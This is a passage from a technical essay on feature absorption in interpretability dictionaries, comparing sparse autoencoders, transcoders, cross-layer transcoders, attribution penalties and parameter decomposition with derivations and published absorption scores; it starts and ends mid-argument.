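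Researchers have continued to use output training to improve fidelity. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) applied Karvonen's fine-tuning to transcoders and found that it can improve the network's performance when a transcoder replaces the original component. For absorption, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a different method. The team trained JumpReLU dictionaries with a version of the Matryoshka loss, partly because earlier work had found that this loss reduces absorption.

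## Do transcoders absorb less than sparse autoencoders?

Absorption scores from three language models show no consistent advantage for transcoders over sparse autoencoders. A transcoder is trained to predict the output of a single component, a more local target than the network's final output. Tying the dictionary to a specific computation might have kept general features intact, but the incentive to merge a parent into its child remains.

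### What a transcoder learns to predict

Let $x$ be the input of an MLP layer and $y$ its output. A transcoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

and training reduces $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$ under the usual sparsity penalty or limit. An SAE for the same layer's output would have the same form and the same target, but its encoder would receive $y$ instead of $x$.

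*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) was the first thorough evaluation of transcoders. Transcoders are attractive mainly because they make circuits easier to trace. An MLP is nonlinear, so following one SAE latent's effect through it requires an approximation. A transcoder replaces the MLP, and if we hold attention fixed, each of its latents has a linear effect on the inputs of later latents.

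A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, introduced the skip transcoder. Near an input, a ReLU MLP behaves like a linear map that can have high rank, but a transcoder with $k$ active latents can only represent a map of rank at most $k$. The skip path supplies the rest without using any latents.

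The skip path matters for absorption because the sparsity rule doesn't apply to it. If the MLP responds to the S direction linearly, $W_{skip}$ can write the response for every S word, so the dictionary doesn't need an S latent. The transcoder would then avoid gaps in the parent latent only because it had no parent latent to interpret.

### Parent and child inside an MLP

Suppose the input contains the parent's direction $f_1$, the child's direction $f_2$, or both, and the MLP writes $v_p$ in response to the parent and $v_c$ in response to the child. This is case A, where later computation uses the two features separately. We can reuse the family of dictionaries from the absorption proof, with new decoder columns:

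| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $v_p$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $v_c + \delta v_p$ |

On "short", $\delta$ cancels as it did in the proof, so the transcoder writes exactly $v_p + v_c$ for any $\delta$. The L1 penalty still falls as $\delta$ rises. A single latent that writes $v_p + v_c$ remains the sparser choice, even though the MLP handles the two features separately.

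In case B the MLP writes only $v_p$, regardless of the child. An SAE on the residual stream still has to represent the word "short", because the activation contains it. A transcoder can leave it out and use one S latent for every S word. This is an advantage over a residual-stream SAE, but an SAE trained on the MLP's output has the same advantage, since the word's identity never reaches that output.

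In fact, the output SAE is slightly safer here. It receives the same vector for "short" and "sun", so it can't treat them differently. The transcoder's encoder receives the MLP's input, where the two words differ, and it could use one latent for "short" and another for the remaining S words. With a single parent, that split saves nothing and wastes a latent. But most words have several parents. "Short" starts with S, is an adjective and has five letters. If the MLP responds to each of these and ignores the word itself, merging pays again:

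| MLP's response to "short" | Active latents, one per response | Active latents, merged |
|---|---|---|
| To the parent and the word | 2 | 1 |
| To one parent only | 1 | 1 |
| To three parents, not the word | 3 | 1 |

Every entry in the table reconstructs the output exactly, so case B protects the parent latent only when the child has just one parent that affects the layer's output.

Case C is common in an MLP because its neurons have thresholds. If one neuron fires only when both features are present, a single latent with the same threshold describes it accurately, so merging is correct for that neuron's contribution. But we can't use the prediction error on ordinary text to tell case C from case A.

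### A toy transcoder that merges

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows the three-parent situation in a trained transcoder. The target layer takes the absolute value of each number in its input. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input number is usually zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovered the two neurons for each number almost perfectly.

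Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that fired on $p$ and output all three of its ones. The latents for the first three numbers rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$.

This has the structure of absorption. Whenever $p$ occurs, the first three numbers are all positive, so $p$ is a child of three parents. The child latent produces the output that the parents would have produced, and the parents don't activate. We know that the merged latent misdescribes the target layer, because the layer has no unit for $p$ and processes each number independently. We can rarely be this sure in a language model.

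Olah varied the strength of the sparsity penalty and the frequency of the repeated input, and found that their product determined whether these latents formed. In the absorption proof, the gain from merging likewise grows with $\lambda p_{11}$, the penalty weight times how often parent and child occur together.

The experiment is small, and Olah presents it as an informal note to be read with low confidence. It used a saturating version of the L1 penalty, which behaves more like a count of active latents, because ordinary L1 gave messier dictionaries with duplicated latents. I'd still give the result considerable weight on this narrow point, because the correct answer is known and the transcoder found it until the data made merging worthwhile.

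### A theorem for all dictionary types

Tang and colleagues describe SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders (dictionaries that read and rebuild several layers together) as versions of one problem. In each, an encoder reads one representation and a decoder predicts another, and both are linear combinations of the same underlying features.

Their absorption theorem is about parent features such as "dog", which is present exactly when at least one of its sub-concepts, such as "husky" or "Border Collie", is present. The theorem states that if an encoder has one latent per parent, each firing on all of that parent's sub-concepts, then for any parent there is another encoder in which one sub-concept has its own latent and the parent's latent fires only on the others.

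The construction starts with the sub-concept to which the parent latent responds most weakly and shrinks the latent's encoder row until that response falls below the firing threshold. It then adds a new latent pointing along the missing sub-concept. This latent can be scaled to fire only on that sub-concept, because distinct features overlap by less than a full unit.

This argument doesn't depend on the decoder's target, so it applies equally to transcoders and SAEs. However, the proof doesn't include a sparsity penalty, and it shows only that the absorbed pattern is possible, not that training prefers it.

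Tang and colleagues use a second theorem to connect the pattern to training. It covers any achievable pattern in which each feature belongs to one latent and at least one latent represents several features. For every such pattern, there is a setting of the weights where changing only the decoder can't reduce the loss, and neither can changing only the encoder while keeping the same latents firing. They argue that training can get stuck there. But the intact pattern, in which a single "dog" latent fires for every breed, meets the same conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one pattern over the other.

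The assumptions also fit the "short" example poorly. The analysis approximates the loss using only inputs with a single active feature, which is accurate when features are extremely sparse and independent. A child feature that always occurs with its parent violates the independence assumption. The parent in the theorem is also just a label for a group of sub-concepts, with no direction of its own, whereas the "short" study found an S direction that the model used. Tang and colleagues list the assumptions of independence and extreme sparsity among their limitations, and they don't prove where gradient descent ends up.

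They propose feature anchoring as a remedy, which pulls selected encoder rows and decoder columns toward known directions. In the family from the absorption proof, anchoring the parent's encoder row to $f_1$ adds a penalty proportional to $\delta^2$, so it should discourage absorption directly. The same would hold for any kind of dictionary, but the parent's direction has to be known beforehand. They measured how many features each dictionary recovered but didn't test for absorption.

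### Absorption scores on three models

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the MLP layers of Pythia-160M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and plain transcoders only on Pythia. All used TopK and were trained on eight billion tokens with squared error as the only loss. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output, which the transcoders also predict, so they are the right baseline. The SAEBench absorption scores below are in percent, and lower is better.

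| Model and layer | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 0 | 95.5 ± 5.9 | 54.1 ± 10.5 | 60.3 ± 16.3 |
| Pythia, 2 | 14.5 ± 14.3 | 47.4 ± 19.2 | 33.5 ± 14.8 |
| Pythia, 4 | 19.3 ± 18.7 | 62.2 ± 26.2 | 40.5 ± 17.5 |
| Pythia, 6 | 8.2 ± 15.8 | 15.6 ± 18.9 | 31.3 ± 25.7 |
| Pythia, 8 | 18.1 ± 16.8 | 82.9 ± 23.6 | 45.1 ± 21.7 |
| Pythia, 10 | 36.4 ± 28.9 | 30.5 ± 29.9 | 33.9 ± 25.1 |
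| Llama, 0 | 80.7 ± 12.7 | – | 4.7 ± 2.8 |
| Llama, 2 | 30.2 ± 22.1 | – | 42.3 ± 5.1 |
| Llama, 4 | 46.7 ± 19.4 | – | 60.7 ± 27.5 |
| Llama, 6 | 82.6 ± 8.7 | – | 36.0 ± 14.6 |
| Llama, 8 | 66.1 ± 12.7 | – | 75.1 ± 10.3 |
| Llama, 10 | 44.7 ± 21.0 | – | 52.3 ± 16.2 |
| Llama, 12 | 9.4 ± 11.0 | – | 45.4 ± 18.9 |
| Llama, 14 | 0.1 ± 0.4 | – | 52.0 ± 19.9 |
| Gemma, 10 | 36.3 ± 20.2 | – | 28.6 ± 13.3 |
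| Gemma, 14 | 33.1 ± 19.4 | – | 25.0 ± 18.4 |
| Gemma, 18 | 26.3 ± 23.7 | – | 53.3 ± 19.6 |
| Gemma, 22 | 24.4 ± 22.0 | – | 18.8 ± 29.5 |

Skip transcoders had lower absorption scores than SAEs in 7 of the 18 layers, but their average over all 18 was higher, at 41.0 compared with 37.4. Two of their largest improvements over SAEs were at layer 0, where the SAEs had very high scores. Without those two layers, the averages are 42.1 for skip transcoders and 31.0 for SAEs. On Pythia, plain transcoders scored lower than SAEs in only two of six layers.

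The error bars for the SAE and the skip transcoder don't overlap in only five layers. The skip transcoder does better in three of them (layer 0 in Pythia, layers 0 and 6 in Llama), and the SAE does better in the other two (layers 12 and 14 in Llama). In Llama, the skip transcoder is 76 points better than the SAE at layer 0 but 52 points worse at layer 14.

In their introduction, Paulo and colleagues list reduced absorption among the improvements that transcoders bring. Later they describe transcoders and SAEs as similar on absorption and the results as noisy, and in discussing future work they write that transcoders "can exhibit it just as much as SAEs". The scores support the later statements. Paulo and colleagues reason that a transcoder changes only the objective, which can't make training more efficient. The tie between separate and merged latents is a stronger reason to expect absorption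 in transcoders, since even perfectly efficient training would favor merging.

### Why the scores vary so much

The paper doesn't define its error bars. If they show the spread between letters, each average is more certain than it looks, because a spread of 20 points over 26 letters implies a standard error of about 4. Many of the differences between individual dictionaries would then be real, but they would still have opposite signs at different layers. With only one dictionary of each kind per layer, we can't separate the effect of the objective from random variation between training runs.

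The dictionaries also differed in how well they reconstructed their target. On Gemma, the SAEs explained only 17–22% of the variance in the MLP's output, while the skip transcoders explained 67–82%. This is surprising, since an SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct. An SAE that misses most of the output may also miss much of the letter information, which would make its absorption score hard to interpret. Reconstruction quality was much closer on Pythia, where SAEs and skip transcoders both explained at least 75% of the variance at every layer. On that model, the skip transcoders had worse absorption scores in four of six layers.

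The skip path also makes the SAEBench score harder to interpret, because the score counts only what latents contribute to a letter and ignores any contribution from $W_{skip}$. If the skip path carries most of the letter's direction, the score depends on small overlaps among the latents, which could push it up or down. This can't fully explain the good results at layer 0, because on Pythia the plain transcoder did about as well there as the skip version.

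Paulo and colleagues also do not explain whether, for transcoders, they placed the letter probe on the MLP's input or its output. If the MLP writes little information about the letter, we can conclude little from a low absorption score. The SAE score of 0.1 at Llama's layer 14 could mean that a letter latent fires on every word it should, or that there was hardly any letter information to absorb. Recall figures would distinguish between these explanations.

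Transcoders did better than SAEs on another test, in which a language model read a description of each latent and predicted which passages would activate it, out of 50 that did and 50 that didn't. On Gemma, accuracy was 79.6% for skip transcoders and 75.8% for SAEs, and on Pythia the gap reached 14 points. Absorption could affect this test, unlike one that uses only strongly activating examples. If a latent is described as "words that start with S" but doesn't activate on "short", a prediction that it does is a false positive, and transcoders had fewer false positives. But vague descriptions also cause false positives, so the result is at best weak evidence that transcoder latents miss fewer of the words they should activate on.

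### Matching known neurons

The best evidence in favour of transcoders comes from a network whose units researchers know in advance. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories, with a TopK rule inside each MLP. In their main model, each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active ones contribute on any token:

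$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{in}\,x))$$

The output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, the kind of sparse sum a dictionary should recover. They trained an SAE and a transcoder, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, on the third of the five MLPs. For every neuron, they found the decoder column closest to the vector the neuron writes. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

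They repeated the test with other sparsity settings, including Matryoshka training, and averaged three runs of each:

| Sparsity rule | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| Batch TopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better than the SAE in every comparison, and its reconstruction error was also lower. The SAE could have represented the neurons' output vectors exactly, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain its failure. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. An SAE can reconstruct the output from convenient directions that the network doesn't use, while a transcoder must also predict from the MLP's input when each direction should appear.

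Transcoders' advantage may depend on having a real computation to imitate. On an artificial benchmark with 1,000 independent features, Tang and colleagues found that a TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features and a transcoder 24%, counting a feature as recovered if some encoder row had a similarity to it above 0.95. In their framework, the transcoder's target is another linear combination of the same features, so it contains no thresholds or gates to learn from.

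### Why this isn't an absorption measurement

The similarity score compares only decoder directions, not the tokens on which latents fire, so it misses the gap that absorption leaves in the parent's encoder. A parent latent that didn't fire on any of its children's cases would still count as a perfect match. In the toy model with one parent and one child, a fully merged dictionary would score 1 for the parent and 0.71 for the child, averaging 0.85.

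The size of the SAE's shortfall also suggests a cause other than absorption. Even if every child in a large family had absorbed the parent, the average would only fall toward 0.71. The SAE scored 0.465, so most of its error must come from something else, such as mixing unrelated neurons.

A deeper problem with using these neurons as the correct answer is that they could themselves merge several features. The network learned them under a limit of eight active neurons per token, the same kind of pressure that produces absorption in a TopK SAE. If one neuron can write everything that later layers need about a common word, the network can use the other slots for something else.

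Some neurons that Korznikov and colleagues describe are specific enough to make this plausible. One fires on "listen" in phrases such as "did not listen", and another on "from" in "tired from playing". We don't know whether a more general "listen" neuron exists or, if it does, whether it stops firing after "did not". One could find out by running the absorption test on the neurons themselves, with a probe for "listen" in place of the letter probe.

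The Matryoshka results fit this suspicion. Matryoshka training encourages general latents, so we'd expect it to reduce the match with the neurons if they were specific and had few general parents among them. It did so for both methods. This isn't strong evidence, because Matryoshka training also made reconstruction worse, especially for the transcoder.

If the neurons are merged, a transcoder that copies them describes the network correctly but still has no latent that fires on every case of the parent concept. Merged latents would then be the better choice for explaining this network, but they would be just as unreliable as they are in an SAE for a monitor that has to catch every case of a concept.

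Transcoder latents also follow neurons fairly closely in ordinary networks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise", each covering one cluster of the inputs that activate a neuron. For example, one latent covers transparency in the sense of openness and fairness, and another covers optical transparency. The paper uses "absorption" to describe a latent that fires only when its neuron does, not feature absorption as discussed here. But it notes a related effect in a footnote, where latents for specific clusters can take cases away from a latent that follows the neuron more generally. This division is useful when the neuron mixes unrelated meanings, but would leave gaps in the general latent's coverage if the neuron stands for a real general concept.

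### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a larger relative of the transcoder to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from every layer so far:

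$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the latent activations at layer $\ell'$. Training adds the squared errors across layers and charges each latent $\lambda \tanh(c \lVert w \rVert a)$, where $w$ joins together everything the latent writes to all layers and $c$ is a constant.

This penalty also favours merging. If $v_p$ and $v_c$ now stand for what the parent and child write across all layers, then

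$$\tanh(c\lVert v_p + v_c \rVert) < \tanh(c\lVert v_p \rVert) + \tanh(c\lVert v_c \rVert)$$

whenever both are nonzero. The combined vector is no longer than the two lengths added together, and tanh flattens as its input grows, so one large contribution costs less than two separate ones.

Ameisen and colleagues report both splitting and absorption as limitations of their method. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them, but each relevant latent fired on only some. Latents also became less general as the dictionary grew. They grouped related latents by hand to describe a circuit.

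This is good evidence that cross-layer transcoders split features. It doesn't show whether there was a general "during" latent that failed to fire in some cases where it should have, which would be absorption, or only more specific latents. There is also no SAE for comparison. The blog post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a similar problem, including cases where splitting kept the dictionary from finding the direction that mattered for the computation.

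Letting each latent write to many layers may create another cause of absorption. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a small network that computes logical functions in several steps. The cross-layer transcoder could replace the chain of steps with direct connections from early latents to the final result, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. In the spelling example, an early "short" latent could write the effects of both the word and its first letter directly to every later layer. A later S latent would then be redundant on that word. The paper doesn't test this prediction about absorption.

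Nobody appears to have published absorption scores for cross-layer transcoders, but the dictionaries needed for a fair comparison exist. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) includes SAEs on MLP outputs, and transcoders with and without skip paths, for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, at the same widths and target L0s. It also includes cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models and extra random seeds for some settings. Running one absorption test on all of these would avoid most of the problems with the earlier scores. However, because the dictionaries use Matryoshka training, the test might understate the objective's effect in ordinary dictionaries.

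### A term that breaks the tie

Transcoders fail to favour separate latents because their loss checks only the MLP's output on each training input. Olah tried adding a check on how that output would change if the input changed slightly. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of these sensitivities, and the extra term penalises the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{transcoder} \rVert_F^2$$

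Computing the full table would be expensive, but multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors gives a cheap estimate of the difference.

In the absolute-value experiment, this removed the latent for the repeated input, although the latents for the three separate numbers stayed slightly rotated. On $p$, changing one of the three numbers changes only the corresponding output of the true layer, but with the merged latent it changes all three outputs.

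The same term distinguishes the dictionaries in the absorption proof. Suppose the MLP has one neuron for the parent and one for the child, and each is slightly below its threshold when its feature is absent. On "sun", adding a tiny amount of the child's direction leaves the MLP's output unchanged. In a dictionary with absorption, it weakens the S latent, whose encoder row contains $-\delta f_2$. If $v_p$ has length one, the squared difference between the Jacobians on this input is $\delta^2$. With weight $\mu$ on the new term, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ becomes

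$$-\lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta + \mu\, p_{10}\,\delta^2$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda p_{11} / 2\mu p_{10}$. In the toy model, with equal weights, that gives 0.125, compared with full absorption when $\mu$ is zero. Full absorption also incurs a penalty on "short" itself, because the silent S latent no longer responds to changes in the parent.

Jacobian matching is a downstream-aware term that can reward separate latents even when both dictionaries predict the same output. It is unclear whether this works in a language model. Olah points out that a transcoder might match the Jacobian by adding latents with large weights that barely fire, which add little to an L1 penalty. A real MLP also stores many features in overlapping neurons, which blurs its Jacobian, so an exact match may not be desirable. This blurring could also hide the difference between an S latent that responds to "short"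 and one that doesn't.

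## Would penalising attributions keep the parent latent?

An attribution penalty depends on what each latent contributes, so unlike the end-to-end loss, it can distinguish two dictionaries that produce the same reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues listed the penalty as a possible solution to absorption but didn't test it. For one parent and one child, the penalty is never lower for separate latents than for a merged one, and it is sometimes higher. Decomposing the network's weights instead of its activations prevents the simplest kind of merging, but not another kind.

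### The proposed loss

Anthropic's researchers started from the idea that a feature both represents something about the input and affects what the network does next. They argued that both roles should be sparse, so that a few features describe each activation and only a few affect the output. An ordinary SAE encourages only the first kind of sparsity.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the original activation $a$. It gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in $a$ changes. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, its attribution is

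$$A_i = f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

A latent's attribution is a linear estimate of how much its contribution adds to the network's loss. A negative attribution means the contribution helps the network predict the text. One backward pass through the original network gives the gradient $g$, which is the same for every dictionary.

The full loss is

$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i| + \alpha \sum_i |A_i| + \beta\,\bigl|(a - \hat{a}) \cdot g\bigr|$$

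It adds two terms to the ordinary SAE loss:

- The attribution sparsity penalty, with weight $\alpha$, encourages most latents to have little effect on the network's loss.
- The unexplained attribution penalty, with weight $\beta$, estimates how much the reconstruction error changes the network's loss.

Anthropic's team briefly tried penalising attributions on a one-layer transformer. At first glance, the resulting latents and their usual ones seemed "about equally good", but the team didn't regard this as settling the question. They wrote before anyone had named absorption, so they had no absorption score. A one-layer network is also a weak test of a method that relies on later computation, because very little computation follows the activation.

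### What a parent and child cost

Suppose the activation at "short" contains a vector $p$ for the parent and a vector $c$ for the child. Separate latents write $p$ and $c$, while a merged latent writes $p + c$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, so the unexplained attribution is zero for each. Only the attribution sparsity penalty can differ:

| Effect on the network's loss | $p \cdot g$ | $c \cdot g$ | Separate latents | Merged latent |
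|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features lower it | −2 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Parent raises it, child lowers it | +2 | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| Only the child matters | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 |

The merged latent can't cost more, because of the triangle inequality:

$$|(p + c) \cdot g| \le |p \cdot g| + |c \cdot g|$$

The two sides are equal when the effects have the same sign or one of them is zero. When the signs differ, merging reduces the penalty by twice the magnitude of the smaller effect.

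The parent's and child's attributions could easily have opposite signs in ordinary text. If "-term" follows "short", the word's identity makes the correct continuation more likely, so the child's attribution is negative. The S direction might slightly raise the probability of some other continuation, which would give the parent a small positive attribution. The penalty counts both effects when the latents are separate, but only the difference when they are merged.

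Partial absorption follows the same pattern. If the child latent has absorbed a share $\delta$ of the parent, the penalty on this input is

$$(1-\delta)\,|p \cdot g| + |c \cdot g + \delta\, p \cdot g|$$

When the signs are equal, the attribution penalty doesn't depend on $\delta$. In the table's second row, it falls steadily from 5 to 1 as absorption approaches completion. The ordinary L1 penalty already favours merging, and raising $\alpha$ can't reverse that.

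The argument extends from pairs to any number of latents. Ignoring the decoder's bias, the signed attributions of all the latents sum to $\hat{a} \cdot g$, so their absolute values can't sum to less than $|\hat{a} \cdot g|$. A single latent that writes the whole activation reaches this minimum. The attribution penalty therefore doesn't discourage the extreme form of splitting, where every input has its own latent.

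### What the gradient misses

The penalty also can't distinguish a network that uses the parent and child separately from one that responds only to their combination. The neuron in the earlier example has the response $3\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. When both features are present, its gradient with respect to each is 3, so the estimated effects add up to 6 whether the latents are separate or merged, although the actual response is only 3.

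Switching off each latent and measuring the change would correct this, since the penalty on the merged latent would then be only 3. But if the network used the two features separately and both helped, the penalties would be equal. Better attributions could fix the penalty's errors on combinations, but they still wouldn't make it lower for separate latents than for a merged one.

Another problem is that attributions can understate a direction's importance when the network is confident. For the usual next-token loss, the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is its predicted probability minus 1. If the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.97, the gradient is only −0.03, so the S direction has a small attribution even though the answer depends on it.

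### When the child sometimes appears alone

The penalty on unexplained attribution can reduce absorption if the child sometimes appears without the parent. In those cases, a partly merged latent wrongly adds $\delta p$ to the reconstruction. Besides the $\delta^2$ of squared error from the earlier calculation, this mistake adds $\beta\delta s$ to the new penalty, where $s = |p \cdot g|$ is the network's sensitivity to the parent.

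With $p_{11}$ and $p_{01}$ defined as before, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

$$-\lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta + p_{01}\,\delta^2 + \beta s\, p_{01}\,\delta$$

This leaves out the attribution sparsity penalty, whose effect depends on the signs. The minimum is at

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\,p_{01}} - \frac{\beta s}{2}$$

or at zero if this is negative. If absorption would otherwise settle at 0.4, a value of $\beta s = 0.2$ lowers it to 0.3, and $\beta s = 0.8$ removes it. Squared error alone can't remove it completely, because the squared error of a very small overlap is close to zero.

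This doesn't help with spelling, since "short" never occurs without an initial S. Real dictionaries also have errors in many directions, and the penalty adds up their estimated effects before taking the absolute value. An error that raises the network's loss can therefore cancel one that lowers it.

### Counting connections instead

The gradient of the network's loss combines the effects of all later computation into one number. We could instead look at each latent's connections to individual neurons in later layers. Suppose the S direction affects five of those neurons, and each word's own direction affects 20 different ones.

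On "short", the separate latents have 5 + 20 connections and the merged latent has 25, so the penalties are equal again. If some neurons respond to both features, the merged latent has fewer connections.

The difference appears when we count across the whole dictionary. Suppose 100 words that start with S have their own latents, and an S latent covers the rest:

| Dictionary | S latent | 100 word latents | Total connections |
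|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parent | 5 | 100 × 20 | 2,005 |
| Merged | 5 | 100 × 25 | 2,505 |

The merged dictionary repeats the parent's five connections for every word. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection to sparse dictionaries, which is that as a dictionary grows, its connections can become more numerous and redundant, even if the layer they describe is simple.

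A penalty must therefore count the connections in the whole dictionary if it is to favour a separate parent latent. Averaging the number of active connections over inputs isn't enough, because the repetition can't be seen on any single input.

Even a penalty on the whole dictionary might remove absorption only for rare words. Suppose each connection costs $\kappa$ and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separating the S direction from one word's latent saves $5\kappa$, but it activates an extra latent every time the word appears. If the word's frequency is $q$, separation is worthwhile only when

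$$5\kappa > \lambda q$$

Latents for the most frequent words would be the last to stop absorbing the parent. Anthropic's proposal doesn't include a penalty of this kind, since both of its new terms apply to one input at a time.

### Choosing latents by their gradients

Gradients can also influence which latents fire without adding a penalty. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, introduced gradient SAEs, which modify the TopK rule. Instead of ranking latents by activation alone, a gradient SAE ranks them by

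$$z_i\,\bigl(1 + \gamma\,|d_i \cdot g|\bigr)$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's activation before selection and $\gamma$ sets the influence of the gradient. The selected latents keep their original activations, and the training loss is still reconstruction error.

The motivation for penalising attributions is sound. In the language models that Olmo and colleagues tested, the size of a random change to an activation poorly predicted its effect on the loss, which could vary by three orders of magnitude depending on the change's direction. The gradient predicted the effect better, especially for small changes in later layers.

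When the parent and child features both help, as in the table's first row, a merged latent gets credit for both effects and ranks higher for selection. When their effects oppose each other, its net effect is smaller and it ranks lower. In both cases it uses one of the $k$ places where separate latents need two, so a tight budget still favours it.

Selection by gradient could also create gaps that aren't absorption. Olmo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $10^5$ and report average sensitivities of about 2 to 3 × $10^{-5}$ for groups of latents, so the gradient multiplies a typical latent's score by three or four. A latent whose direction has no effect on the loss gets no boost, so the S latent could go unselected on ordinary text even if no other latent carries the S direction.

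This would be awkward for monitoring. The gradient depends on the next token in the text, so a latent may fire on "short" before some tokens but not others. Running the SAE also requires a partial forward and backward pass through the network.

Most of the experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 small. For the same number of active latents, gradient SAEs preserved the network's predictions slightly better than TopK SAEs and had fewer latents that never fired. On average, adding a gradient SAE latent's direction to the activation raised the probability of its associated tokens more than five times as much as adding a TopK latent's direction did. A merged latent could score well on this test, since it writes the directions of both features.

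The evidence on splitting doesn't favour gradient SAEs. On average, their decoder directions had closer neighbours than those of the TopK or end-to-end SAEs. Latents with close neighbours also tended to point in directions that affect the loss more strongly. Olmo and colleagues suggest that the SAE may devote more latents to these directions, but say it is unclear whether this causes more harmful splitting.

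The median latent in a gradient SAE fired on 0.24% of tokens, compared with 0.43% for TopK and 1.10% for end-to-end SAEs. We'd expect splitting or absorption to make latents more specific, but the dictionaries could also have learned different concepts. Olmo and colleagues report no absorption score. Attribution-guided distillation of Matryoshka SAEs also uses gradients to choose latents, but it changes the sparsity rule at the same time.

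### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which represents the weights as a sum of parts. It trains the parts to meet three requirements:

- Added together, they equal the original weights.
- On each input, a few of them reproduce the network's output.
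- Each part is simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate every part's effect on the output. It then runs the network with only the $k$ most important parts and trains them to produce the original output.

APD needed a lot of compute and worked only with carefully chosen settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it with SPD. Each part is now a rank-one matrix $u v^\top$, which reads one direction $v$ from the layer's input and writes one direction $u$ to its output. This resembles a transcoder latent without a firing threshold, with $v$ as the encoder row and $u$ as the decoder column.

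SPD uses a small network, not gradients, to predict how much each part matters on each input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each part by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A part with importance 1 therefore stays at full strength, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. A penalty on importance encourages SPD to use as few parts as possible.

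### Why simple merging fails

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ contains a part $w_p$ that responds to the parent and a part $w_c$ that responds to the child:

$$W = w_p + w_c$$

The separate decomposition uses $w_p$ on "sun" and both parts on "short". To use only one part on "short", we might keep $w_p$ for "sun" and create a merged part $w_p + w_c$ for "short". But the parts then add up to

$$w_p + (w_p + w_c) = 2w_p + w_c$$

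This counts the parent twice, so it breaks the rule that the parts must sum to the original weights. An SAE has no such rule, so it can repeat the parent's direction in any number of latents.

The sum rule isn't enough by itself, because we could add a third part, $-w_p$, that corrects the total but is never used. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme version of this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where they imagine a decomposition with a separate part for every input, plus one unused part that corrects the sum.

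SPD's random masks catch the trick. On "short", the merged part has importance 1, while $w_p$ and $-w_p$ have importance 0 and random strengths $m_1$ and $m_2$. The masked weights are

$$(1 + m_1 - m_2)\,w_p + w_c$$

The parent's contribution could be anywhere from zero to twice its correct size, and the output would change with it. The sum rule prevents this kind of merging when paired with the requirement that unused parts be harmless in any combination.

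### A merged decomposition that passes

In the merged dictionary from the absorption proof, the parent latent's encoder subtracts the child's direction. We can build the same thing from weights.

Let the parent's part be $u_p v_p^\top$ and the child's part be $u_c v_c^\top$. Assume that $v_p$ measures only the parent's strength, that $v_c$ measures only the child's, and that each feature has strength 1 when present. Now replace the parts with

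$$u_p\,(v_p - v_c)^\top \qquad \text{and} \qquad (u_p + u_c)\,v_c^\top$$

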